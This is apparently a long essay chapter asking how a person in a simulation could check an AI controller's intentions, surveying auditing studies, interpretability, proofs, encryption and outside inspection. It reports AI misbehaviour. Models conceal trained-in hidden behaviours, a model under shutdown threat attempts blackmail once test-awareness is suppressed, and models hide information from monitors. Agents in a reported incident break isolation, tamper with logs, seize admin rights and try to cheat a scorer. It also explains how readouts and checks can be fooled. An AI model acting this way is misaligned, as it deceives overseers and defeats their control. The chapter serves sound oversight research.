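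Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including flattery and secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then made up to ten guesses. It found the hidden behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time through ordinary conversation alone. The most successful tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue, raised the rate to 58 per cent without looking inside the model.

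Tools that worked on internal states raised success from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for some of the easier models, but made little difference on models trained with example conversations. One tool, which pushed the internal states towards honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3 per cent. The poor results were partly due to the investigator, which sometimes failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence a tool had provided. The tools might rank differently with a better investigator.

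Suppose, optimistically, that an audit would find a bad controller's hidden aim 58 per cent of the time and would never accuse a good one. If Mara initially thought there was a 50 per cent chance that her controller was good, a clean audit would raise that to 1 ÷ (1 + 0.42), or about 70 per cent. That would be useful, but the 58 per cent figure comes from models that were far less capable than her controller and had no plan of their own for avoiding detection.

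What a successful audit shows also depends on whether the model was trying to hide. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three sabotaging models and cleared both harmless ones. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), about models that deliberately underperform, warns that such games reveal how methods fail but can't supply reliable detection rates, since its own game had ten models and one team of auditors. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* judged in April 2025 that interpretability was very far from providing the confidence needed for a safety case based on understanding the system.

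### Why a readout of concepts is not a readout of intentions

The lens lists concepts without showing how they are related. Suppose inspectors read the controller's states as it writes to Mara and find "sister", "letter" and "deceive". The controller may be planning to forge a letter, but it may equally have noticed that somebody else forged one, or be deciding against a white lie. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and add that some readouts make no sense to them and that an idea with no single-word name may not appear clearly.

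One of their experiments shows that the concepts found inside a model can differ greatly from what it does. They put Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company, where it learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Anyone who treated these words as a statement of intent would have expected blackmail, but the model attempted it in none of 180 runs.

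The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", a sign that the model had recognised the test. When the researchers suppressed this group of concepts and ran the scenario again, the model now attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the others it still refused on moral grounds, so only some of its good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Mara has wondered whether her controller behaves well because somebody may be watching. An inspector with access to its internal states could suppress the concept of an observer and see what changed, which nobody could do by watching from the town.

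A readout with nothing alarming in it is harder to interpret than an alarming one. The model continued in Spanish without using the concept that the lens had found, and a well-practised habit of deception might likewise run without "deceive" appearing anywhere in the readout. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility and don't claim that monitoring these concepts is enough. Models can also influence what the lens shows. When the researchers told a model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying an unrelated sentence, "orange" appeared. When they told models to ignore a concept, it appeared much less often but didn't vanish. A controller that was far more capable than these models and knew about the lens might control the readout better.

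Developers can also shape the readout through training. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to write about ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Words such as "honest" then became more prominent in its internal states even when nobody interrupted. In a test of whether it would admit to having faked a software bug, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppressing the new concepts brought the score back to 0.22, so they were affecting its conduct. An inspector who found "honest" in the controller's states would need the same check to learn whether the concept affected what the controller did.

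### What Rice's theorem rules out

Since reading a few states leaves so much uncertain, Mara might prefer a mathematical proof that the controller's program is safe. People sometimes reply that Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, makes this impossible. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

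No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever ring the town bell. Suppose one could. For any program P that never touches the bell, we could write a new program that runs P and then rings the bell. The new program rings the bell only if P finishes, so the checker could tell whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs. The same argument shows that no checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever harm Mara.

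Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that settles every case. It doesn't, as people often assume, rule out proving important things about particular programs. For example, it is easy to verify that a program that prints "good morning" and stops will not harm Mara. A checker may also return "don't know". If Mara accepted only controllers that had been proved safe, she would reject some safe ones, but she wouldn't accept an unsafe one through a failure of the checker.

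Programmers can also write a program and its proof together. In 2009, a team in Australia completed a computer-checked proof that the core of the seL4 operating system does what its specification requires. The proof covered about 8,700 lines of code, which the engineers had designed with the proof in mind. Nobody designs the weights of a large language model this way. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that explanations built up from the weights can give a lot of confidence, but that researchers had so far produced them only for toy language models.

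The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so somebody could in principle check them all. This is impractical, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A bigger obstacle for Mara is that a proof needs an exact statement, and "means her well" has no agreed formal definition. A controller could satisfy "keeps her reported contentment above 8 out of 10" by drugging her. "Does what she would choose if she knew more" requires a definition of a better-informed Mara, which nobody has. "Never changes her stored memories unless she has pressed the approval key" is precise enough to prove, and that guarantee would make her much safer, but the controller could still talk her into pressing the key.

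Rice's theorem doesn't apply directly to intentions, because it concerns what programs do, and two programs with different aims can do exactly the same things. Mara might still settle for a proof about the AI's conduct if it covered enough of what she fears.

### Whose tools does the inspector use?

The inspectors described so far had real access to the AI. But Mara would be reading a screen in the town library, and the controller produces what that screen shows.

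Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write *source code*, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions the machine can run. Thompson imagined a compiler with two secret additions. When it translated the program that checks passwords, it would insert a hidden way in. When it translated a new version of the compiler, it would insert both additions into that version. The attacker could then delete the additions from the source code. Anyone who read the source code of both programs would find nothing wrong, but the machine would let the attacker in.

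Thompson concluded that reading source code can't protect people from tools they didn't make themselves. His example was a compiler, but someone could hide the same kind of backdoor at a lower level, even in the hardware.

Mara depends on the controller for every tool she has. It could show her the code of a kinder program, or its own code with a few pages missing. If she asked for the Jacobian lens, it could display "care", "Mara" and "honest", whatever the real result was. She could do the calculation by hand instead of using its software, but if each state had 8,000 numbers, one readout at one layer would need 64 million multiplications before she could compute the word scores. At one per second, this would take her about two years of nonstop work. Even then, she would have proved only that the arithmetic was right for the numbers the controller gave her.

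A person would be in a better position if the AI controlled only the reports she receives, because she could carry a copy of its program to another machine or bring an engineer to open the computer's case. If the AI runs her mind as well as her environment, she can't rely on her own checking of a proof, because the AI could make a false proof look sound to her, as Descartes's demon could.

Programmers can defend against Thompson's attack by translating the same source code with a second compiler from an unrelated maker and comparing the results. For Mara, the equivalent would be inspectors outside the controller's reach and a way for their findings to get to her unaltered.

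### Can transparency damage trust?

Even with accurate tools, more openness might not give Mara better grounds for trust. The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her 2002 Reith Lectures that transparency can encourage deception. People who know that the public will read everything they write may distort the truth, which makes the extra material less credible. For example, a head teacher who expects a pupil's parents to see a reference may write something bland that helps nobody.

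C. Thi Nguyen argues in *Transparency is Surveillance* that making experts justify themselves to the public can do more harm than O'Neill feared. Experts often have good reasons that outsiders can't follow. If they have to explain every decision, they may invent simpler reasons for show, which was O'Neill's worry. They may also stop doing whatever they can't explain, and the public then loses the expertise it was relying on. A doctor who can't put into words why a patient looks ill might send him home because the chart is normal.

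The controller knows far more than Mara, so this could easily happen to her. Suppose it infers from thousands of small signs that a new medicine for her mind would harm her in ten years, but it can't explain those signs in terms she understands. If it is allowed to act only on reasons she can check, it has to either give her the medicine or make up a reason to withhold it. Her insistence on understanding the controller would then make even a kind one serve her worse.

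One reply to O'Neill is that her argument applies to what people write for an audience. An AI's internal states are closer to a blood test than to a reference, because they aren't composed to impress whoever reads them. That advantage lasts only while inspection doesn't shape the states. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that when developers monitor a model's written reasoning and penalise what they find, the model can learn to hide information in innocent-looking text. Training a model to produce pleasing readouts from a lens might also teach it to hide information. O'Neill's head teacher suggests a practical rule, which is to keep some methods of inspection out of training altogether.

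Nguyen still supports transparency because it exposes corruption, and a public that gave it up would be at the mercy of corrupt experts. In a talk for the SRI seminar series, he said trust and transparency are both necessary but in "essential tension", so we can only compromise between them. A compromise for Mara might let the controller act on reasons she can't follow when it treats her cold, but require a reason she can check before it changes her memory. Losing some of the controller's expertise matters less in the second case, because she can refuse the change and remain as she is.

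Transparency may also become a way of managing the person who receives it. *Transparency as Manipulation?* (2022) raises this worry about public explanations of algorithms. Klenk (2023), in *Algorithmic transparency and manipulation*, shares the worry but thinks earlier writers were wrong to tie manipulation to exploiting people's weaknesses. On his account, a manipulator chooses whatever influence works and is indifferent to whether it helps the other person see the real reasons. The controller would be manipulating Mara if it gave her millions of pages of accurate logs because people who receive logs tend to stop asking questions.

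## Checks that depend on something the AI does not control

Mara can't repeat the controller's work, but checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A sudoku might take her an hour to solve and a minute to check. In the 1980s, computer scientists discovered that a weak checker can verify much more by asking questions the other side can't predict. This lets her test claims from someone far more capable whom she doesn't trust, as long as there is something they don't control, such as a coin flip they can't see.

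### Two maps and a coin

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* in 1985. A *prover*, who has unlimited computing power and may lie, tries to convince a *verifier*, who has very little computing power, that a claim is true. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her of a false one.

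Suppose the controller shows Mara two railway maps, which mathematicians would call *graphs*, and claims that no renaming of the stations would turn one into the other. She can check this herself when the maps are small. For example, renaming can't turn a single ring of six stations into two separate triangles, even though both maps have six lines and every station has two neighbours. But twenty stations have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible renamings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. Quicker methods exist, but on a large enough map she couldn't carry those out either.

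She can test the claim as follows:

1. She tosses a coin where the controller can't see it, and picks map A for heads or map B for tails.
2. She shuffles the station names at random and redraws the map with the new names.
3. She shows the controller only the redrawn map and asks which one she started from.

If the maps are different, the controller can work out which one matches her drawing and will be right every time. If they are the same map under different names, her drawing is equally likely to have come from either, so it doesn't reveal how the coin landed. The controller can then only guess, and will be right half the time, so its chance of passing 20 rounds is (½)²⁰, or about one in a million.

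If Mara began at even odds that the claim was true, 20 correct answers would raise the odds to about a million to one. Two thousand days of kind treatment couldn't raise them that much, because a bad controller can choose to be kind every day but could only guess every coin toss correctly by luck.

### Proofs of much larger claims

Building on work by Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan, Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can verify a very large class of claims. His result is usually written IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems that have interactive proofs with a verifier of limited computing power. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board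 game Hex, on a board of any size. Working this out might take longer than the age of the universe, but a prover who knew the answer could convince Mara in a conversation of manageable length.

The method turns the claim into a statement about a very large sum. Suppose the sum covers every way of setting 100 switches to 0 or 1, about 10³⁰ cases. Mara asks the controller for a short formula in *x*, the position of the first switch, that gives the sum over all settings of the other 99. The formula's values at 0 and 1 should add up to the claimed total.

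Suppose the true formula is 2*x* + 1, so the total is 1 + 3 = 4. A controller that claims the total is 13 needs a false formula, such as *x* + 6, whose values are 6 and 7. Mara doesn't know the true formula. She picks a random whole number from 0 to 999, substitutes it for *x*, and asks the controller to defend the result as the sum over the remaining 99 switches. The two formulas agree only at *x* = 5, where both give 11. Unless she picks 5, the controller now has to defend a false total for a smaller sum. They repeat this until no switches are left, and Mara can calculate the last value herself. If every formula were a straight line and she chose from a billion numbers each time, a false claim would pass all 100 steps at most about once in ten million attempts.

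Mara can announce each number as soon as she picks it, because the controller has already committed to a formula. In the map test, her coin has to stay secret until the controller answers. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that any claim that has an interactive proof with secret coins also has one with open coins.

### What fails as control grows

If the controller only decided what reports Mara received, she could toss a real coin and shuffle the stations on paper. But if it controls her senses, it decides how the coin lands and sees whatever she writes down. She then has to make the random choice and redraw the map in her head, so she can only use small maps.

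People are also bad at choosing randomly. If the controller could predict her choice of map 90 per cent of the time, it would get a false claim through 20 rounds about 12 per cent of the time, and she would need 132 rounds to bring that chance back down to one in a million. The test with sums suits her better, because she only has to think of a number after hearing the formula. She should also memorise the formula, since the controller could change a written copy.

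A *probabilistically checkable proof* is written out in full, in a form that spreads any error through the whole text. A reader checks a few characters chosen at random, and can repeat this until a false proof would almost certainly have failed. This works only if the text is fixed before the prover learns where she will look. If she read the proof in the town library, an AI that controlled her environment could compute each page as she opened it and make it fit what she had already read.

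Neither the map test nor the formula test proves anything if the controller runs her mind, because it can then know her choices in advance, if only by running a copy of her first and seeing what the copy picks. It passes the map test whether or not the maps differ, and it can pick the false formula *x* + 6 because it knows that she is about to say 5.

Mara could still check a short certificate that needs no random choice. In 1903, Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is not prime by multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard. Finding those factors reportedly took him three years of Sundays, but Mara could repeat the multiplication in about an hour. Even a controller that foresaw her every thought couldn't make two whole numbers with the wrong product pass a correct multiplication. But if it can alter her reasoning or memory, it can make her believe she did the multiplication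 and got the right answer.

All these protocols prove mathematical statements, and "the controller means Mara well" isn't one. The controller could perhaps prove that a certain program, given a certain input, won't touch her stored memories in its first trillion steps. Mara would still need somebody to look at the machine to know whether this was the program running the town.

### A sensor that the AI doesn't know about

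Christiano and colleagues imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault by looking for plans whose predicted camera footage would please the owner. A plan that let a thief put a screen showing the diamond in front of the camera would meet that goal. The owner could hide a scale under the diamond, on a separate circuit, and keep its readings out of everything the AI learns from. There would then be no particular reason to expect a plan that fools the camera to fool the scale too, so she could use the scale to check whether the AI is protecting the diamond or only its image on camera.

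The AI may find out about the scale anyway. An AI that understands the vault well enough to run it might notice an extra cable, or reason that careful owners usually hide something. Finding the scale wouldn't matter if the AI cared about the diamond. But if it had learned to produce whatever a person with access to all the known sensors would approve of, it would start to fool the scale as well.

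The scale also loses its value if the owner uses it to improve the AI. Suppose that, of 100 AIs she might train, 10 would guard the diamond, 1 would happen to fool both the camera and the scale, and 89 would fool only the camera. If she trains one and it passes the secret check, the chance that it guards the diamond is 10 in 11. If it fails, she can scrap it and train another, and the same odds apply to the next one that passes. But if she keeps adjusting the AI that failed until the scale reads correctly, the scale has become part of the training, and she may only be teaching the AI to fool it. Machine-learning researchers keep a final set of test data hidden for the same reason.

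A more ambitious scheme would train the AI to predict the readings of sensors placed at random throughout the vault. The owner could then ask what a sensor would show where there isn't one, and a thief would have to fool cameras at every possible angle. But an AI that knows a sensor doesn't exist may not predict its readings sensibly. If the owner trusts only the sensors that do exist, she again has to keep improving them as the AI finds new ways to fool them.

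Mara can't hide a sensor from the controller, because it computes everything in her town. Someone outside the simulation could put a meter on the building's power cable. If the controller ran a hundred copies of her to find out which forged letter she would accept, the meter might show an unexplained rise in electricity use, which someone would then need to tell her about.

### Encrypting the resident's mind

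Several of these checks fail because the controller can read Mara's thoughts. *Homomorphic encryption* might stop it from doing so while it still runs her mind. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada compares encrypted data to a message in a locked box that only the holder of a secret key can open. With ordinary encryption, a computer has to open the box before it can use the contents. With homomorphic encryption, it can work on the contents while the box stays locked. For addition, this means

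Dec(Enc(a) ⊕ Enc(b)) = a + b

where Enc locks a number, Dec unlocks it, and ⊕ is the operation that the computer carries out on the locked numbers.

As a simplified example, suppose Mara's sister wants a stranger to add 12 and 30 without learning either number. She secretly adds 700 to each and gives the stranger 712 and 730. The stranger returns 1,442, and she subtracts 1,400 to get 42. Real schemes are much harder to break. They can also handle multiplication, so in principle they can run any program, including a mind.

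In a message to a mailing list, Resch (2017) described giving someone an encrypted copy of his brain state. They would compute a year of its activity without being able to read it. When he decrypted the result, he would have his brain as it would be a year later.

Mara also needs surroundings. *Cryptographic life* describes a hypothetical program that comes with a public key. Whoever runs it can encrypt an input but can't read the program. The controller could encrypt the view from Mara's window and feed it to her. But her movements and words would come out encrypted too, so an unencrypted town couldn't respond when she opened a door. Either the whole town would have to run under encryption, or somebody with the decryption key would have to decrypt her movements and words and pass them on. In the second case, the controller would have roughly the same access as if her mind ran on a sealed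 computer.

The host, unlike the owner of a sealed computer, could still stop Mara, copy her, or return her to an earlier state, since none of this requires reading the data. If it wanted her consent to a change, it could ask, rewind her when she refused, and try different wording. If each wording had a 2 per cent chance of working, the chance of at least one yes in a hundred attempts would be about 87 per cent, and Mara would remember being asked only once. Rewinding would also ruin the map test. If the host guessed wrong and Mara told it so, it could take her back a minute and give the right answer.

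The host could alter her mind without reading it. If it knew which part of the encrypted file represented a certain kind of receptor in her brain, it could weaken all those receptors at once, which might work like a sedative. To prevent this, the person with the key would need proof that the host had run the correct program and nothing else. Computer scientists have developed such proofs from interactive proofs, so a weak outside computer could check them.

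It isn't obvious that an encrypted Mara would feel anything. Resch asked how an encrypted mind could access its own thoughts without the key. If it has no experience, a program could behave just like a person without experiencing anything. *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) goes further and uses a simplified form of the encryption to argue that uploading in general won't reproduce the original person's experience. If that is right, there is no Mara to protect, encrypted or not. Anyone who thinks an ordinary upload can be conscious has to explain why encrypting the data would make a difference when the calculation is the same.

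The more immediate obstacle is that computing on encrypted data is still far slower than ordinary computing. Mara wouldn't notice the delay if her town slowed down with her, but her sister outside would. If encryption made Mara a thousand times slower than people outside, for example, her sister would wait nearly three years for her to get through a day.

### What outside inspectors depend on

People outside the town would have to hold the keys, read the power meter and look at the machine. Mara would have to rely on these people, who would themselves depend on whoever let them in.

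In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, wrote an outside account of the break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. It seems their main aim was to learn how the program that scored their tasks worked so that they could cheat it.

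The investigators could read the agents' private reasoning, so they learned far more than anyone watching the attack from outside could have. But OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and selected the records. It first supplied about 285 transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and added 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the board.

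To test whether this collection was complete, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. As with Mara's coin, nobody who selected the transcripts could have known which messages the team would draw. The team concluded that the agents in the collection produced well over 95 per cent of the board's activity. But the test couldn't reveal an agent that had left no trace on the board.

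The agents had also interfered with the evidence. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, they had made the record show a different command from the one they had run, though every case METR found was a small experiment. By 19 July, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored the message board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had changed the board significantly but couldn't rule it out.

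The biggest weakness was that people couldn't read so much material in six days. The team gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models whose agents had taken part in the attack. These copies wrote well over a thousand pages, made errors that the team didn't notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that they lied, but wasn't confident that it would have noticed. If Mara's inspectors asked the controller to summarise its own logs, they would face a similar problem with a much more capable summariser.

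With more time, investigators could look further into what the agents wanted. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should find out whether an agent would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had encouraged its behaviour. METR expects a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months.

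### Inspectors who stay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to having *embedded evaluators*, outsiders with continuing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same.

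More than 100 researchers and others soon signed an open letter about what would make such inspections credible. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says AI companies should not own or govern the evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on what they find. It also says evaluators should control what they publish, and each company should admit several organisations and let them disagree in public. Mara would want the same conditions. If the controller's owners picked the only inspector and could end the contract after an unfavourable report, a favourable one would be weak evidence.

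The companies and evaluators soon disagreed about publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited people familiar with the talks who said that in early October both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before already reached their own conclusions and chose what to publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it removes confidential information and doesn't seek to approve whole reports.

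Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving METR and three other organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering them unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and conversations with staff where an evaluation needs them. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, one of the four, is sending six people for four months to test whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors.

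Critics thought this fell well short of what Altman had promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that such work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the access over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the organisations credible and the work valuable, but agreed that the company hadn't kept the promise.

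These restrictions matter because an inspector can learn from employees and casual messages what to ask for. If she sees only the files she requests, she won't learn about the ones she didn't know existed. Apollo did win the right to explain publicly what its access didn't cover, so readers can judge how much to trust an inspection that found no problems.

An inspector can have good access and still leave the public with little to check. METR worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprinted its report in German. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence that METR had found most telling. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. An inspector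 would probably leave Mara in a similar position, perhaps telling her that the controller seemed safe, for reasons she could neither see nor follow.

### A right to leave

Mara would need less proof of the controller's intentions if she could leave whenever its conduct worried her. If the controller needed residents, the risk of losing her would also give it a reason to treat them well. But a controller that was indifferent to her might welcome her departure because it would free up hardware.

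For an upload, the right to leave means little without somewhere to go. Another host would have to be able to run her mind, have room for her, and accept her without the controller's permission, and someone would have to pay for the electricity. She would also have to be free to want to leave, because a controller that could edit her mind could allow her to go but remove her desire to.

Moving a program normally means copying it and deleting the original. If the controller sent a copy of Mara to a new host and kept the original running, one Mara would be free and another would still be in the town, perhaps believing that the transfer had failed. The free Mara couldn't tell from her own experience that the other was still running. Her right to leave would therefore depend on inspectors at the old host who could confirm that the original had been deleted and search for copies missing from the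 official list.

She might ask to hear from residents who had already left, but their letters would pass through the controller, and those who regretted staying too long might no longer be alive to write.

### Dividing control among several AIs

Three AIs could share control, with one running the town, another running Mara's mind, and a third carrying her letters. If the first asked the second to edit Mara's mind, the second could refuse, and the third could tell people outside about the request.

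If each of three AIs independently had a 20 per cent chance of being bad, the chance that all three were bad would be only 0.8 per cent. But AIs from the same company, or trained on similar data, may share a flaw. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a common flaw makes all three bad, and that otherwise each independently has an 11 per cent chance of being bad. Each AI still has about a 20 per cent chance of being bad, but the chance that all three are bad is now about 10 per cent.

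Separation would also let Mara test larger claims. A verifier with two provers who can't communicate can compare their answers, as a detective does with two suspects questioned in different rooms. In 1990, Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that this extends interactive proofs to a class of problems believed to be much larger than PSPACE. The method works only if the provers can't communicate, because otherwise they can agree on a consistent set of lies.

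The Hugging Face incident suggests how hard that may be to guarantee. OpenAI's agents ran in separate environments, but all could install software from the same internal store. METR describes how they noticed one another's activity there and left messages in the names of folders they created. Within hours of the first message on the main board, more than 50 agents had joined in, and they later divided up the work and warned newcomers about information that might get them disqualified. They had good reason to cooperate, because they were copies of only two models and most of them had the same problem, an impossible task. AIs with opposed aims might not cooperate, but three AIs could also reach an agreement if their only common interest was keeping Mara uninformed.

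A division of powers needs at least one AI that will report the others to somebody who can act. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent that recognised another agent's conduct as malicious and decided not to take part. An honest AI that only refused to take part would avoid harming Mara, but it wouldn't protect her from the other two.

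### How Mara could recognise a real message

Suppose a visitor arrives in town and says she is an inspector from outside. She shows Mara a badge and a favourable report, and offers to take her through a door to another host. The controller could have made the visitor, the badge and whatever is behind the door. Asking the visitor about a private detail from Mara's old life won't help, because the controller can use Mara's memories.

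Mara could have prepared a better check before her scan. Her sister could have chosen two prime numbers of about 300 digits each, kept them secret, and given Mara only their product to memorise. They could have agreed that her sister would reveal the primes if, and only if, inspectors she trusted had examined the controller and were satisfied. If Mara later received two numbers and their product matched the one she had memorised, the message would almost certainly have come from her sister. Multiplying them by hand takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, or 25 hours at one per second, plus many additions.

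Unlike the stuck drawer, this test would still work if the controller could read Mara's memory, because the product isn't secret. The controller would need the factors, and nobody knows a practical way to find them for a number that size with ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could find them, and so might a mathematical method that humans haven't discovered, so her sister would be wise to choose a harder puzzle. The controller could also try to persuade Mara to skip the multiplication.

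Mara's sister would need a different number for each message, because once she had sent a pair of primes through the controller, it could show them to Mara again years later. She could give Mara one number for each year's inspection and another for a genuine exit. If Mara then woke in a hospital bed with her sister beside her, Mara could ask for the factors before believing she was out. The controller could block any of these signals, so Mara could conclude little from not receiving one, but it couldn't forge them without factoring the numbers or stealing the primes from her sister.

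Even this check fails if the controller also controls Mara's mind. It could choose two primes, multiply them, and replace the number in her memory with the product. Encrypting her mind would make the number much harder to find and replace. But if the claim that her mind was encrypted came in the message with the correct factors, she would have to consider that a controller able to edit her memory could have arranged for her to receive that message.

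## How characters in fiction discover that their world is controlled

Novelists and film-makers have often put characters in a position like Mara's, and most of those characters find out the truth by inferring it from something they notice. Such an inference would work outside the story only if the character would probably not have noticed the same thing had the conclusion been false.

### The repeated day

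Guy Burckhardt, an office worker in Frederik Pohl's *The Tunnel Under the World* (1955), wakes on 15 June from a dream of an explosion. His town, Tylerton, looks normal, but the man at the cigar stand offers him a brand he has never heard of, and his manager is absent on the day the tax returns are due. That night he falls asleep suddenly. He then wakes from the same dream, again on 15 June. The reader sees at once that the day has restarted, but Burckhardt does not remember the day before.

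He finds out by accident. A light switch breaks, and when he goes to the cellar to change a fuse, he finds metal under the cement floor and behind the brick walls. A boat he built turns out to be a rough frame. He is still underneath it when he falls asleep. In the morning he remembers everything, but the newspaper is dated 15 June again and the switch works.

An acquaintance called Swanson also remembers the repeated days, which suggests that Burckhardt isn't mad. Swanson remembers them because he has been spending his nights in a locked darkroom. He has noticed that nearly everyone does the same things every day, while about a dozen people change their jobs and clothes, and he concludes that those dozen work for whoever runs the town. The two men follow a tunnel to an office, where Burckhardt reads a progress report on a cigarette campaign. He works out that advertisers test their slogans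 on the town each day and then erase the day from everyone's memory.

Burckhardt understands the controllers' purpose before he learns what he is. He thinks he is a kidnapped man who can go to the FBI. Then he shoots one of the staff and finds copper wire instead of blood. She tells him that he is a robot too. The explosion killed all 21,000 people in Tylerton, and a businessman called Dorchin had their minds copied into machines. When Burckhardt walks out of the factory, he reaches the edge of a table. Tylerton is a physical model populated by miniature machines, not a simulated world like Mara's, but its residents are in much the same position.

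The report is unusually good evidence of intentions, because Dorchin's staff wrote it for each other. Mara would learn as much from the controller's private papers, but only if she knew that it hadn't left them for her to find. Dorchin is candid once Burckhardt has caught him. He lets Burckhardt walk out and see the table, since the truth can do no harm when, as the robot explains, "all errors are canceled out at midnight". The story ends with Burckhardt waking from his dream on 15 June, while a loudspeaker outside broadcasts instructions on how to vote.

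His reasoning is sound, but it depends on comparing two days. Suppose Dorchin's crews miss one resident in 10,000 each night. About two people would then wake every morning with yesterday's memories. But the crews would miss the same person two nights in a row by chance only about once in 13 years, so anyone who noticed the date would have to hide the next night to keep the memory, as Swanson does. Mara cannot hide, because her controller runs her mind.

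### The vanished colleague and the missing road

Daniel F. Galouye's 1964 novel was published under two titles, *Counterfeit World* and *Simulacron-3*, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Galouye, Daniel F*. Its hero, Douglas Hall, works on a computer simulation of a city, built to replace opinion polls. The simulated inhabitants are conscious, and nearly all of them are unaware that they are simulated. Hall's colleague Morton Lynch vanishes in his presence, and Hall finds that nobody else remembers him. Later, Hall drives into the countryside and reaches a point where the road ends and nothing lies beyond it. He concludes that his own world is also a simulation.

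When only one person remembers a colleague, a false memory is usually a much better explanation than that the colleague was deleted, so Hall is sensible to suspect first that he is losing his mind. Mara would have to take deletion more seriously because she knows her controller could do it. But if she remembered a neighbour whom nobody else recalled, the controller might have removed the neighbour and overlooked her memory, or it might have given her a memory of someone who never existed.

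The missing road is harder to explain away. A person might find such a gap in a world whose builders had saved effort by leaving out places that nobody visits. *Online Appendices for Reality+*, Chalmers's supplement to his book, has a section on these "shortcut simulations". But Hall finds the gap only because he reaches it before the machine has filled it in, and an operator who could pause him could prevent that. If the next hill took an hour to compute, the operator could stop Hall for that hour, and he would drive on without noticing. He would reach an unfinished road only if the operator were careless or had to keep the simulation synchronized with events outside.

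The teaser printed at the front of the paperback gives away the scene, so readers didn't need to work any of this out. A mailing-list message headed *Re: How To Live In A Simulation* quotes the teaser: "The road ended a hundred feet away!"

Hall thinks of simulation partly because he makes simulated people for a living. Professor Corcoran, in one of Lem's stories about the space traveller Ijon Tichy, has the same reason to suspect it. He keeps artificial minds in a row of iron boxes, and a drum of recordings supplies everything the minds experience. One of them has guessed the truth about its world, where it is considered mad. Corcoran then admits that he and Tichy may themselves be minds in boxes in somebody else's room.

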